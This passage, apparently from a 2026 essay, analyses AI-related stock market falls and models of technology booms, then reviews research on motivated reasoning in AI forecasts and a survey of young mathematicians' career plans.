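*Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (Choe, Linas and Trading Economics, 2026) reports falls in individual shares that help separate these explanations.

| Company | Fall on 23 February | Named in the memo? | Other possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.4% | No | Claude Code |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | No | A new Anthropic security tool |
| AppLovin | 9.1% | No | Existing worries about AI rivals |
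| KKR | 9% | Yes | Existing worries about loans to software companies |
| American Express | 7.3% | Yes | Tariffs that reduce consumer spending |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes | Tariffs that reduce consumer spending |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | No | A snowstorm |

The best evidence for the memo's influence is that DoorDash and American Express fell six or seven times as much as the S&P 500. Tariffs do not explain so large a difference well, since neither company depends mainly on selling imported goods. But reporters picked these few examples because the falls were large. A fair test would compare every company in the memo with similar companies that Citrini left out.

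The evidence for an effect on the whole market is weaker. Edwards (2026), in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up to the realization*, reports that S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the index outside trading hours, were down only 0.22% early on Monday morning, although the tariff had been public since Saturday and the memo since Sunday. Shares rose briefly after trading began. Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) reports a fall of 1.6% on 12 February, ten days before the memo was published, also amid worries about companies that AI might replace.

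Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says the fall may have been the first "partly caused" by self-published fiction. "Partly" seems right, because the memo probably deepened the falls in some of the companies it named, but the market might well have fallen that day anyway. A 1% fall is also ordinary, since the S&P 500 has lost that much on about one trading day in ten over the long run.

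### The economists' replies

The most detailed reply came from Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. He also described an effect, missing from the memo, that would slow the replacement of workers. If companies everywhere replaced workers with AI, demand would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks.

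The second point is the better one, though falling hardware costs could weaken the brake over time. The job figures don't contradict the memo, in which the economy still looks healthy for most of 2026. (A scenario that fits any data available today doesn't gain much support from them either.)

Most of the other critics focused on spending. *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked where AI companies' revenue would come from if nobody could afford to buy anything. Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times made the related point that if AI produces a great deal, total consumption or investment must also be high.

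Citrini's typical company pays its workers $30 million less. Of that, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the rest to shareholders, or to customers through lower prices. Suppose the workers would have spent 90% of the money, or $27 million. If the new recipients also spend 90%, demand doesn't change. If they spend only 60%, demand falls by $9 million unless companies invest more. The national accounts would still balance after such a fall, but at a lower level of output.

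So a recession of this kind is possible, but central banks know how to respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates, which encourages borrowing and investment. Citrini is right that rate cuts wouldn't restore the value of human work, but that is a problem of who receives the income rather than of total spending. Lichtenberg reports some support for the memo on this point. During the "Engels' pause" in early industrial Britain, output per person rose for decades while wages stagnated.

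Paul Krugman argues in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that AI wouldn't reduce total demand, but he allows one exception. If the losers had large debts, they might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. Krugman says there is no evidence for that, but he doesn't discuss the mortgages and private loans that take up much of Citrini's memo, which are the part of its case that most needed an answer.

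Krugman compared the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened some listeners who were already uneasy about depression and war. Like the play, the memo contained no new facts.

### The falls of November

The autumn decline was much larger. *Tug-of-War* (Yardeni, 2026) dates the S&P 500's record high to 6 October and its low to 20 November. *6 reasons stocks are falling, and what you should do about it* (CBS News, 2026) reports that on 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, its seventh daily loss in a row, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.3%. The Nasdaq lost 10% over the week, its worst week since March 2020.

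| Date in 2026 | S&P 500 | Compared with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February, before the memo | 6,910 | |
| 6 October | about 7,817 | Record |
| 20 November | 6,910 | −11.6% |
| 23 November | 7,237 | −7.4% |
| 1 December | 7,404 | −5.3% |
| 4 December | 7,292 | −6.7% |

At its low in November, the index was almost where it had been on the last trading day before the memo. By the end of 4 December, it had recovered about two-fifths of the fall. It lost 1.5% that day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026).

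Citrini had also imagined a peak in October 2026, with the S&P 500 near 8,000. The match is striking but mostly luck, because the real economy was very different from the one in the memo. Citrini imagined job openings falling below 5.5 million that October. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) gives the actual figure as 7.7 million, the most since May 2024. In the memo, the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 4.3%, but the actual yield was 5.08% in early December.

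Investors' main fear in November was the opposite of the one in the memo. They doubted that AI would earn enough, and the heaviest losses were among the companies that build it. Over the month, semiconductor shares fell 11.7% and the S&P 500 fell 3.1%. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) connects the fall to several events:

- The Federal Reserve's September rate rise, its first since before the summer of 2023, made it more expensive to borrow for data centres.
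- Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections and promised tougher regulation of AI and fewer new data centres.
- Jensen Huang resigned in November as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

Each of these is real news that could lower a careful estimate of AI companies' profits. But Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, called the fall an "AI Panic Attack" that the state of the economy didn't justify. He had been predicting since September that shares would be worth buying after the midterms, so he wasn't neutral.

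The rebound gives him some support. Nvidia reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November. The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that Nvidia rose 31.5%, its biggest daily gain since 2003, and the S&P 500 rose 4.73%. Even if Nvidia made up a tenth of the index, its gain would account for about 3.2 percentage points of that, and the other companies would have risen by about 1.8% on average, which is a lot for one appointment at one company.

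Interest rates and the election can't explain the rebound. Democrats were still set to control the next Congress, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) reports that by 2 December traders were almost certain of another rate rise. Either Huang mattered a great deal to the whole industry, or many investors had been looking for a reason to buy again.

### A boom and bust without a mistake

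The finance professors Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi have argued since the 2000s that a new technology can cause a boom and bust in share prices even if every investor is rational. The first part of their argument follows from a standard formula for the price of a share:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − dividend growth)

A share that will pay a $1 dividend next year is worth $25 if investors require an 8% return and dividends are certain to grow by 4% a year. If growth is instead equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the share will be worth about $17 at the lower rate and $50 at the higher one, so its average value is about $33. Uncertainty raises the price by a third because the gain from high growth is larger than the loss from low growth.

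If growth then turns out to be 2%, the price halves. The $33 price was fair given what anyone knew at the time, though it would look like an obvious bubble in hindsight.

The second part concerns risk. While a technology plays a small part in the economy, investors can protect themselves by owning many other assets. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they require a higher return. If the required return rises from 8% to 9%, the $25 share falls to about $22 even if expected growth improves from 4% to 4.5%. Pástor and Veronesi studied the spread of American railways before the Civil War and of the internet in the 1990s, and found patterns in both that fit their model.

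AI fits this description fairly well, since its profits are very uncertain and its costs now affect bond markets, electricity and elections. On this account, the November fall could partly mean that AI had become too important for investors to diversify away from. The argument explains a one-day rebound of 4.7% less well, because neither the technology nor its share of the economy changed over that weekend.

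### Booms that depend on mistakes

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, starts from investors who do make a mistake. They see good returns on AI investments and assume that the extra return is permanent. This optimism raises share prices, and higher prices encourage companies to build more data centres. The extra return never materialises, so investors slowly give up on it. Their remaining optimism after *t* years is

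*x* = *x*₀ ÷ (1 + *h* × *t*)

where *x*₀ is the extra yearly return they expected at first and *h* is how quickly they learn.

Meanwhile, the new data centres shift income from workers to the owners of capital, whose saving lowers interest rates. Lower rates make it worthwhile to keep more capital. If companies build enough before the optimism fades, the economy can sustain the larger capital stock afterwards. Otherwise the boom collapses and the economy returns to where it began.

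Suppose the boom needs at least 3% of extra optimism at the start, 1.5% after two years and none after five. Investors who begin at 4% and learn slowly, with *h* at 0.25, still have 2.7% after two years and 1.8% after five, so the boom succeeds. If they learn faster, with *h* at 1, they have only 1.3% after two years, which is less than the 1.5% needed, and the boom fails. Caballero concludes that how long a mistaken belief lasts matters as much as how strong it is.

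Share prices have to fall back in both cases, and the investors who paid too much bear the losses. In the successful case, the capital remains and workers' wages are higher, although their share of income is smaller. The model is an illustration, and Caballero doesn't estimate how much capital would be enough or whether the United States has that much.

Robert Shiller's account of bubbles depends more on how people talk to each other. In *Narrative Economics* (2019), he compares popular stories to epidemics. If each new reader passes a story on to 1.2 others, the number of new readers per round grows sixfold in ten rounds, whereas at 0.9 it falls by about two-thirds. A small difference in how memorable a story is can therefore affect its spread more than whether it is true. Citrini's memo had memorable details, including invented headlines, exact dates and a friend who lost a $180,000 job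 at Salesforce and now drove for Uber.

Shiller's theory explains why an essay without new facts could affect prices, which the other two accounts don't explain well. But researchers can easily find a popular story after almost any fall. To test the theory, they would also have to count the stories that spread just as widely without affecting prices.

### How to recognise an anxious fall

The accounts have different implications for later prices. If prices fell because rational investors learned something, nobody should be able to predict a recovery. If investors were too anxious, prices should tend to rise afterwards by more than the usual reward for risk. One rebound can't show this, especially one that began with real news about Nvidia, so a researcher would need to study many similar falls.

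Surveys offer more direct evidence. If investors give the same odds for AI's profits before and after a fall but say they have become less willing to take risks, anxiety drove the fall. After the crash of October 1987, when American shares lost about a fifth of their value in a day, Shiller asked investors what had influenced them. Most had reacted to the falling prices rather than to any particular news. In 2014 Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer found that investors expect high returns after prices have risen, when actual returns tend to be lower. Their finding supports Caballero's assumption, though not for AI in particular.

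Comparing industries also helps explain the falls. The Dow has fewer technology companies, but it still fell 1.9% on 20 November, which suggests general anxiety or forced selling. On 4 December, technology shares fell 3.8% while health care rose 1.6%, so investors that day seem to have reassessed technology companies rather than become less willing to take risks in general.

### How fear can change the result

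Investors' forecasts can affect how AI develops because investors fund it. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will earn $1.1 billion a year after running costs and wear. If its builder can raise money at 8%, financing costs $800 million a year and the project makes a profit. If anxious lenders demand 12%, financing costs $1.2 billion a year, more than the project would earn, and the builder cancels. AI companies then have less computing power to sell, and their revenue disappoints, as the lenders feared.

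The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published six days after the November low, warns that AI's financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion. The Bank says these arrangements could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

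It also found that hedge funds had made recent falls worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. These funds were selling because others were, and need not have changed their minds about AI. The damage to other markets was limited, but the Bank warned that in a more severe shock the same funds might have to sell government bonds too.

Investor anxiety can also slow the wider economy, because households spend less when their shares lose value. Goldman Sachs estimated in February that a 10% fall in share prices lasting through the second quarter would lower US growth in 2026 by about half a percentage point. That is larger than the effect many economists expect AI to have on growth in a typical year this decade. The autumn fall would have to last much longer than it has so far to do similar damage.

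Large technology companies can pay for some data centres from their own profits, so lenders can't stop the investment completely. Smaller builders that depend on borrowing are more exposed. Forecasters who predict growth from AI by 2030 therefore also predict, usually without saying so, that investors will keep paying for AI.

### What a crash or a boom would prove

The Nasdaq fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002. The internet still changed how people work and shop, and American productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004. Investors had correctly expected the technology to matter but misjudged how much profit particular companies would make from it, and how soon.

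Share prices depend on profits rather than output, so AI could transform the economy and still cause shareholders heavy losses if competition kept profits low. Prices could also rise sharply without much economic growth if a few companies mainly took customers from their rivals.

A crash would still be some evidence. Suppose someone gives transformative growth a 10% chance. They think AI shares have a 60% chance of crashing within five years if it is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. After a crash, their estimate should fall to

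(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 8%

After five years without a crash, it should rise to about 18%. Neither result would justify much confidence, because crashes are common whether or not a technology turns out to be important.

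## Motivated reasoning among optimists and sceptics

People can draw opposite conclusions about the economy from the same market crash or AI result, and each side often suspects the other of believing what suits it. This suspicion is sometimes correct, but it is hard to prove, and proof of motivated reasoning is weaker evidence against a conclusion than people tend to think.

### What counts as motivated reasoning

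Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants or needs. Wishful thinking is the variety that makes a feared outcome seem less likely or a desired one more likely. Thaler (2020), in *Do People Engage in Motivated Reasoning*, adds it as an extra term to the standard rule for updating beliefs:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence × motive

For someone with no bias, the motive is 1. If a piece of news is twice as likely when AI is about to cause a boom as when it isn't, its strength is 2.

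| Person | Chance of a boom before the news | Strength they give the news | Motive | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased reader | 20% | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Investor who wants a boom | 20% | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Reader who honestly overrates the news | 20% | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Worker who dreads a boom | 20% | 2 | ½ | 20% |
| Unbiased doubter | 11% | 2 | 1 | 20% |

The investor and the reader who made an honest mistake both arrive at a forecast of 50%. The worker and the doubter both arrive at 20%, though the doubter reasoned perfectly from a lower starting point. A liar might privately believe 33% and announce 50%. Nobody can distinguish these people by their forecasts alone, so researchers testing for motivated reasoning have to change what people want while keeping the evidence the same.

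### Patterns that might bring a shock

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, did this in five experiments with 1,714 participants. In the first, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for about a seventh of a second and had to say whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial they learned which tilt, if it appeared, would bring a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock to the wrist a few seconds later. Their answers could not affect the shock, and correct answers could earn them money, so they had good reason to report what they saw.

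Participants were right 72.3% of the time when the pattern was harmless and 68.6% when it was dangerous. The other four experiments took place online, with money at risk instead of shocks.

| Experiment | Participants | Threat | Task | Accuracy lost on threatening patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Electric shock | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 4 points |
| 2 | 221 | Losing 10p or £5 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 17 points |
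| 3 | 426 | Losing £1 | Judge the overall tilt of eight patterns | 4 points |
| 4 | 407 | Losing £1 | Say whether more dots are red or blue | 8 points |
| 5 | 300 (and 300 who could gain money) | Losing 50p | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 14 points |

Across the first four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1% on harmless patterns and 69.8% on threatening ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the threat reduced people's advantage over guessing by almost a third.

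Engelmann and colleagues had expected people to trade comfort against cost. In their model, the amount of wishful thinking is

2*σqZ* ÷ (*M* + 2*λ*)

where *q* is the chance that a threatening pattern brings the bad outcome, *Z* is how bad that outcome is, and *σ* is how much the person suffers while waiting for it. *M* is the reward for accuracy. The last term, *λ*, is how hard it is to believe something other than what one saw, which is harder when the evidence is clear.

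The experiments fully supported only the prediction that clearer evidence reduces wishful thinking. Wishful thinking was greater for harder patterns in all four experiments. In the first, it was about 2 points for the easiest patterns and 8 for the hardest. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious but did not clearly increase their wishful thinking.

Larger rewards for accuracy did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments, even when the reward rose from 5p to £10. People took longer and said they concentrated more, but they had seen only a glimpse of the evidence, and extra effort could not improve it. In the fourth experiment, they had up to 40 seconds to look at 100 dots, so they could count them. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never did, and showed no significant wishful thinking. Among people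 who sometimes counted, the larger reward reduced wishful thinking because it led them to collect better evidence.

Having a stake in a public bet, such as the one between Gordon and Brynjolfsson, discourages people from saying things they don't believe and may lead them to look at the data. It can't do much about wishful thinking when there is little evidence to check, as with a forecast of growth in 2050.

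In the fifth experiment, half the participants started with £16 and lost 50p for each pattern of one kind. The other half started with nothing and gained 50p for each. Both groups expected to finish with £8, but only the people facing losses showed wishful thinking. Those facing gains leaned slightly the other way and missed some of the patterns that would pay them, perhaps to guard against disappointment.

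Applied to AI, this suggests that fear of losing a job distorts judgement more than hope of getting rich does. However, builders and investors also have a lot to lose. If AI disappoints, a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres suffers a loss rather than missing out on a gain.

The experiments can't show how large the bias is in a forecast made over months and debated with colleagues. Participants who were wishful in half of the trials tended to be wishful in the rest, but others were consistently pessimistic. In an earlier version of the paper, Engelmann and colleagues (2022) found no correlation between wishful thinking in the laboratory and worry about climate change, so the tendency may not carry over to large public questions.

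### Hoping for a better world

Many people would like AI to end poverty or cure diseases, and this might bias them even if they have no money or career at stake. To test something similar, Thaler asked 1,030 Americans questions such as what share of children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years. Each person gave a guess they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess, and they judged whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong.

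The message contained no information about its source, because each person had already said that higher and lower were equally likely. Anyone who trusted "more children survive" over "fewer children survive" could only be doing so because they preferred it. On average, people gave good news a 57.7% chance of being true and bad news 58.5%, a difference well within chance. (The correct answer was 50%, so they trusted both kinds of news a little too much.)

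Thaler had found clear bias with the same method on questions about politics or people's own performance, and he could rule out an effect half that size here. So hope for strangers seems to be a weak motive, and a threat to one's own money, body or self-image a stronger one. An AI researcher who hopes AI will cure cancer may be biased less by that hope than by having publicly predicted it for ten years.

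### How people read evidence about AI

The best demonstration of bias about AI itself comes from Germany. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, gave 1,692 people a small table of results from an invented study of parking permits:

| Who handled the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 |

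The AI did better here, satisfying 83% of applicants compared with the clerks' 78%, but a reader has to calculate the percentages to see this. Other participants saw the two sets of numbers swapped, and some saw the same numbers labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B".

With the neutral labels, people's attitudes to AI made no difference to their answers. With the real labels, people were about 20 percentage points more likely to be right if the correct answer strongly suited their attitude to AI, and more than 20 points less likely if it strongly conflicted with that attitude. Enthusiasts were more likely to misread tables in which the clerks did better, and people who disliked AI were more likely to misread tables in which AI did better. A second study of 2,464 people found similar effects for self-driving cars. For predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend, unwelcome results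 lowered accuracy but welcome ones did not raise it.

A less damning explanation is that people who couldn't work out the table may have fallen back on what they already believed, which is a reasonable way to guess and doesn't require wanting a particular answer. Only 52% of people in the parking study chose the right answer, hardly better than chance. Hemesath and Tepe also raise the possibility that people doubt the source of data that contradict them. Either way, a person's attitude to AI can determine what they take from statistics, and most evidence about AI and growth is harder to read than this table.

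In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) found people more willing to revise their views. They surveyed 5,147 working-age Americans and Germans in early 2019. More than half expected digital technology and automation to raise unemployment, and only about a tenth expected them to lower it. Some respondents then read that a study of industrial robots in 17 countries had found no fall in total hours worked. Their worry about unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations, roughly the difference between Americans who trust the government and those who don't.

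Pessimists about technology changed their views the most in the experiment, so they weren't simply defending their pessimism. But the evidence was reassuring, and wishful thinkers would have welcomed it. A fair test for wishful thinking would also have given some people a study that found large job losses. Because the evidence was about robots, the experiment can't show whether people who became calmer also became more accurate about the AI of 2026.

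In the same survey, more than a quarter of respondents worried about losing their own jobs within five years, but this worry had a correlation of less than 0.1 with their forecast of national unemployment. This undermines the common guess that pessimistic forecasts come from fear for one's own job. Working conditions and past unemployment predicted that fear. In the United States, political views better predicted the national forecast, with the left more worried than the right. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, note that AI is not yet a strongly polarising political issue, so party loyalty may distort forecasts more in future.

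Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date makes people take a forecast more seriously. In a March 2024 study of 2,440 Americans, they told separate groups that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the date hardly affected when people expected job losses or which policies they supported. Its account of their worries is inconsistent, describing people as slightly more anxious when the date was nearer but also reporting that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly.

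Menon and Zhang call these beliefs "stubborn", but people can hold to a belief without being biased. A reader who thought 2026 was implausible had good reason not to change their plans, and AI has not replaced workers on that scale so far. The experiment shows that a date given by unnamed experts without reasons doesn't persuade many people, but it doesn't test whether they should be persuaded.

### What each side would like to be true

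Higher expectations of AI raise the salaries, share values and reputations of the people who build it. These people also want their work to matter. Investors who already own AI shares gain when others become optimistic too. All of them can be biased without lying, because someone who spends every day with colleagues who expect a transformation will easily notice the evidence for one.

Sceptics may want to believe forecasts of small effects because large effects could threaten their jobs or devalue skills that took them twenty years to learn. An economist who has published a low estimate has a reputation to defend, just as a company founder does. Expecting life to go on as before is also more comfortable.

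Fear can push estimates up as well. Some people expect the worst to avoid disappointment, which psychologists call defensive pessimism. Campaigners against AI also get more attention when the danger looks large. Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* (2026) describes British students changing their career plans because of AI, despite little evidence that entry-level jobs were disappearing. The comparison isn't decisive, because the underlying report surveyed only 30 employers, who may not want to frighten applicants.

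Fear can explain both why some workers deny that AI will take their jobs and why others exaggerate the risk, so pointing to fear does not help anyone decide which forecast is wrong.

Some statements are hard to explain as simple self-interest. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. A cynic could call this advertising because it implies that the product is powerful, but it also gives governments a reason to tax or restrict the product.

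### "They want it to be true, so discount it"

How much to discount a forecast depends on what the speaker would have said if the facts were different. Suppose a reader gives a boom a 20% chance and then hears a forecast from an independent expert or the head of an AI company.

| Speaker | Predicts a boom if one is coming | Predicts a boom if none is coming | Reader's estimate after "boom" | Reader's estimate after "no boom" |
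|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Company head | 99% | 90% | 22% | 2% |

The company head's prediction of a boom is almost no evidence that one will happen, so the reader's estimate should stay close to 20%. Many people mistakenly treat the prediction as a reason to expect no boom. The motive weakens the prediction as evidence for a boom without making it evidence against one. If the company head predicts no boom, however, the reader should take that very seriously.

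This arithmetic matters much less when a reader can check the work than when they have to take someone's word for it. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a list of the problems, pointed out that the solutions were already in published papers. That December dsleo (2025), a sceptical blogger, mocked such announcements as the work of "AI evangelists", usually from OpenAI. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results, and these were new. The company had the same motive both times, so a reader who judged by motive would have been right to dismiss the first announcement but wrong to dismiss the second. Waiting for mathematicians to check the results would have given the right answer in both cases.

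The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines and that people have not yet worked through it. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician behind the proof, wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Members of the Lean community ran the check independently, and Alpöge's employer has no bearing on whether the steps are valid.

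No program can check a growth forecast in that way. The arithmetic may be sound while the inputs reflect the forecaster's hopes, so a motive is a good reason to examine the inputs more closely. A reader who distrusts the scenarios from Korinek and colleagues because of their link to Anthropic can lower the assumed rate of use and see how GDP changes, which is more informative than pointing out who paid for the paper. Suspicion is more useful when the data are private, because an AI company can choose which internal results to publish and outsiders can't see what it left out.

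If self-interest strongly shaped forecasts, employees of AI companies should predict much faster growth than academic economists. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the two groups had the same median forecast, though few industry employees took part. The AI experts did expect more growth than economists if AI progress was rapid, which could reflect hope, knowledge of the technology, or ignorance of past technologies. Still, the equal medians count against dismissing high forecasts as the industry's wishful thinking.

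### The young mathematicians

Mathematicians have recently watched AI become good at their work, so they are a hard test for theories of motivated reasoning. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. According to DeepTech, they had planned to survey only their own department, but the questionnaire spread.

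Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 69.9% of the young mathematicians surveyed thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous few months. Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) reports that only 9% had become more likely to stay. About 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a job that could lead to tenure, and 77% felt less motivated to do research.

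These people had a stronger motive than almost anyone to believe that AI would stall. As recently as February, Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, had offered them a reassuring view. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, quotes him calling mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no language model produce a genuinely new idea. The blog agrees but warns that this could change quickly.

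The evidence then changed. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude had found a counterexample in higher dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. OpenAI's ten results followed on 1 August. The next day Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at Caltech, published an essay, quoted by Coda Story, that called language models "an existential threat to the mathematical community". The survey covered changes since roughly mid-July, and nearly all respondents had answered by 6 October, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

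The order of events counts against the idea that threatened professionals simply deny what they fear. It fits the pattern experiments, in which wishful thinking shrank as the evidence became clearer, since a published theorem is fairly clear evidence of what AI can do.

The survey of mathematicians is less clear evidence about jobs, and their forecasts on that subject could be too gloomy. It was voluntary, and people upset about AI may have been the most eager to answer. Respondents also had to recall how they had felt months before, and those who are discouraged now may remember being more confident than they were. While 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, only 8% had decided to do so.

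Career plans can also collapse for reasons unrelated to AI. *Before the Exodus?*, a survey of 916 young biomedical scientists after the changes to American research funding in early 2025, found that the share who expected to stay in academia had dropped 22 percentage points in six months. Tight funding may have worried the mathematicians too, but the AI results better explain a change since July 2026.

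Respondents' spending is better evidence of what they believed. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, yet about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT, some of them out of modest stipends. These subscribers presumably think it works. But like the technology companies, they may be paying mainly to keep up with their rivals, so their spending is weak evidence of how much mathematics as a whole will gain.

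Established mathematicians often sound more cheerful. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him "at this stage in my career". Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes interviews with more than 20 mathematicians, from prominent professors to new graduate students, many of whom were optimistic. Job security may make optimism easier for professors, but a professor with a permanent post and a student without one can agree completely about AI and still have good reason to feel differently about it.

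Readers can assess the argument Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) make in *Mathematics of the Future* without knowing anything about the pair's careers. They accept that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, but expect mathematicians to move towards understanding, judging and explaining what AI finds, and universities to hire people for those abilities instead of for their lists of papers. The argument's weak point is whether universities will pay as many people to do this work, and a student who replies that it is easy for people at MIT to say has not addressed that question.

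Forecasters can also make large mistakes without a motive. About a month before the Riemann hypothesis was solved, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, estimated that people and AI would solve it together around 2050. The AI researchers in the 2024 survey that Todd cites have different things to gain and lose from AI, but their median forecast was wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Tao and the researchers probably extrapolated from a trend that was about to steepen.

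The survey is good evidence that new AI results changed its respondents' plans and morale. It is hardly any evidence for forecasts of GDP or national unemployment, because a profession can shrink or lose heart without visibly affecting either. Counting job advertisements in a few years will show whether academic jobs in mathematics have become scarcer.

### Checks on one's own reaction

Readers can run a version of the German experiment on themselves. When a study reports that AI raised a firm's output, they can replace "AI" with "technology A" and work out what the results show before putting the label back. They can also imagine that the study had found the opposite. If that result would have made them ask about the sample size, they have reason to ask about it anyway.

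Another check is to imagine having a different personal stake while everything else stays the same. A translator can imagine having retired last year, and a shareholder can imagine having sold their shares. If the translator's estimate of the chance of a boom then rises from 10% to 20%, something other than evidence was lowering it. The exercise is quick, but it works less well for people who can't imagine the change vividly.

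It helps to write down separately how likely the change is and how bad it would be for oneself, since one feeling might otherwise determine both answers. A graduate student who reads about a new proof may be right to raise their estimate of the harm a great deal and of the likelihood only slightly, but someone who feels only dread is likely to raise both.

Finding a motive behind a forecast is no reason to adopt the opposite view, because both comforting and frightening forecasts can be correct. In the pattern experiments, wishful thinking made people more accurate when the pattern really was harmless.

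When the answer still seems to depend on mood, looking for something to count is more promising than trying harder to be objective, which is unlikely to help much because the participants who concentrated on a vanished pattern did no better. For example, someone convinced that AI is taking graduate jobs can compare vacancies in occupations that are exposed to AI and those that are not. A person who is sure AI is useless can give it ten tasks from their own work and record how many it gets right.

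## How to calibrate a forecast of a change without precedent

A forecaster can build a forecast of growth in the 2040s from steps that other people can examine one at a time. Nobody can check the forecast itself within months, the way they can settle some questions by counting vacancies or failed tasks. The example here is the chance that US real GDP grows by more than 7% a year on average from 2045 to 2049, a pace at which an economy doubles in about ten years.

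### Choosing a comparison

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar past cases. The hard part is deciding which cases are similar.

| Comparison | What happened | US growth if it happened again |
|---|---|---|
| The early 2020s | Growth of 2.4% a year | 2.4% |
| The computer boom of the 1990s | TFP growth rose by about 0.6 points | About 3% |
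| The postwar boom, 1951–1973 | Growth of about 4% a year | About 4% |
| Industrialisation, counted in points | Growth per person rose by about 0.8 points | About 3% |
| Industrialisation, counted as a multiple | Growth per person rose about fivefold | About 10% |
| China after 1980 | Growth of about 10% a year for three decades | About 10% |

Industrialisation appears twice because it supports two very different forecasts. British output per person grew by very roughly 0.2% a year before 1700 and 1% a year in the middle of the nineteenth century. Adding the same 0.8 points to today's 2% growth per person gives 2.8%, which would make for a good decade. Multiplying today's rate by five, as industrialisation did, gives 10%, which no rich country has ever sustained. We can't tell from history which calculation is right for AI. China built factories and cities fast enough to grow by 10% a year,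 so that pace of building is possible, but it was adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

A bad comparison can mislead even an excellent economist. In 1998, when America was already well into its computer boom, Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine (Smith, 2026, *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*).

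Past investment booms offer another comparison. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the AI buildout will average 3.63% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecoms booms. The projection is a good reason to expect large effects on suppliers and lenders, but weaker evidence about what the data centres will produce.

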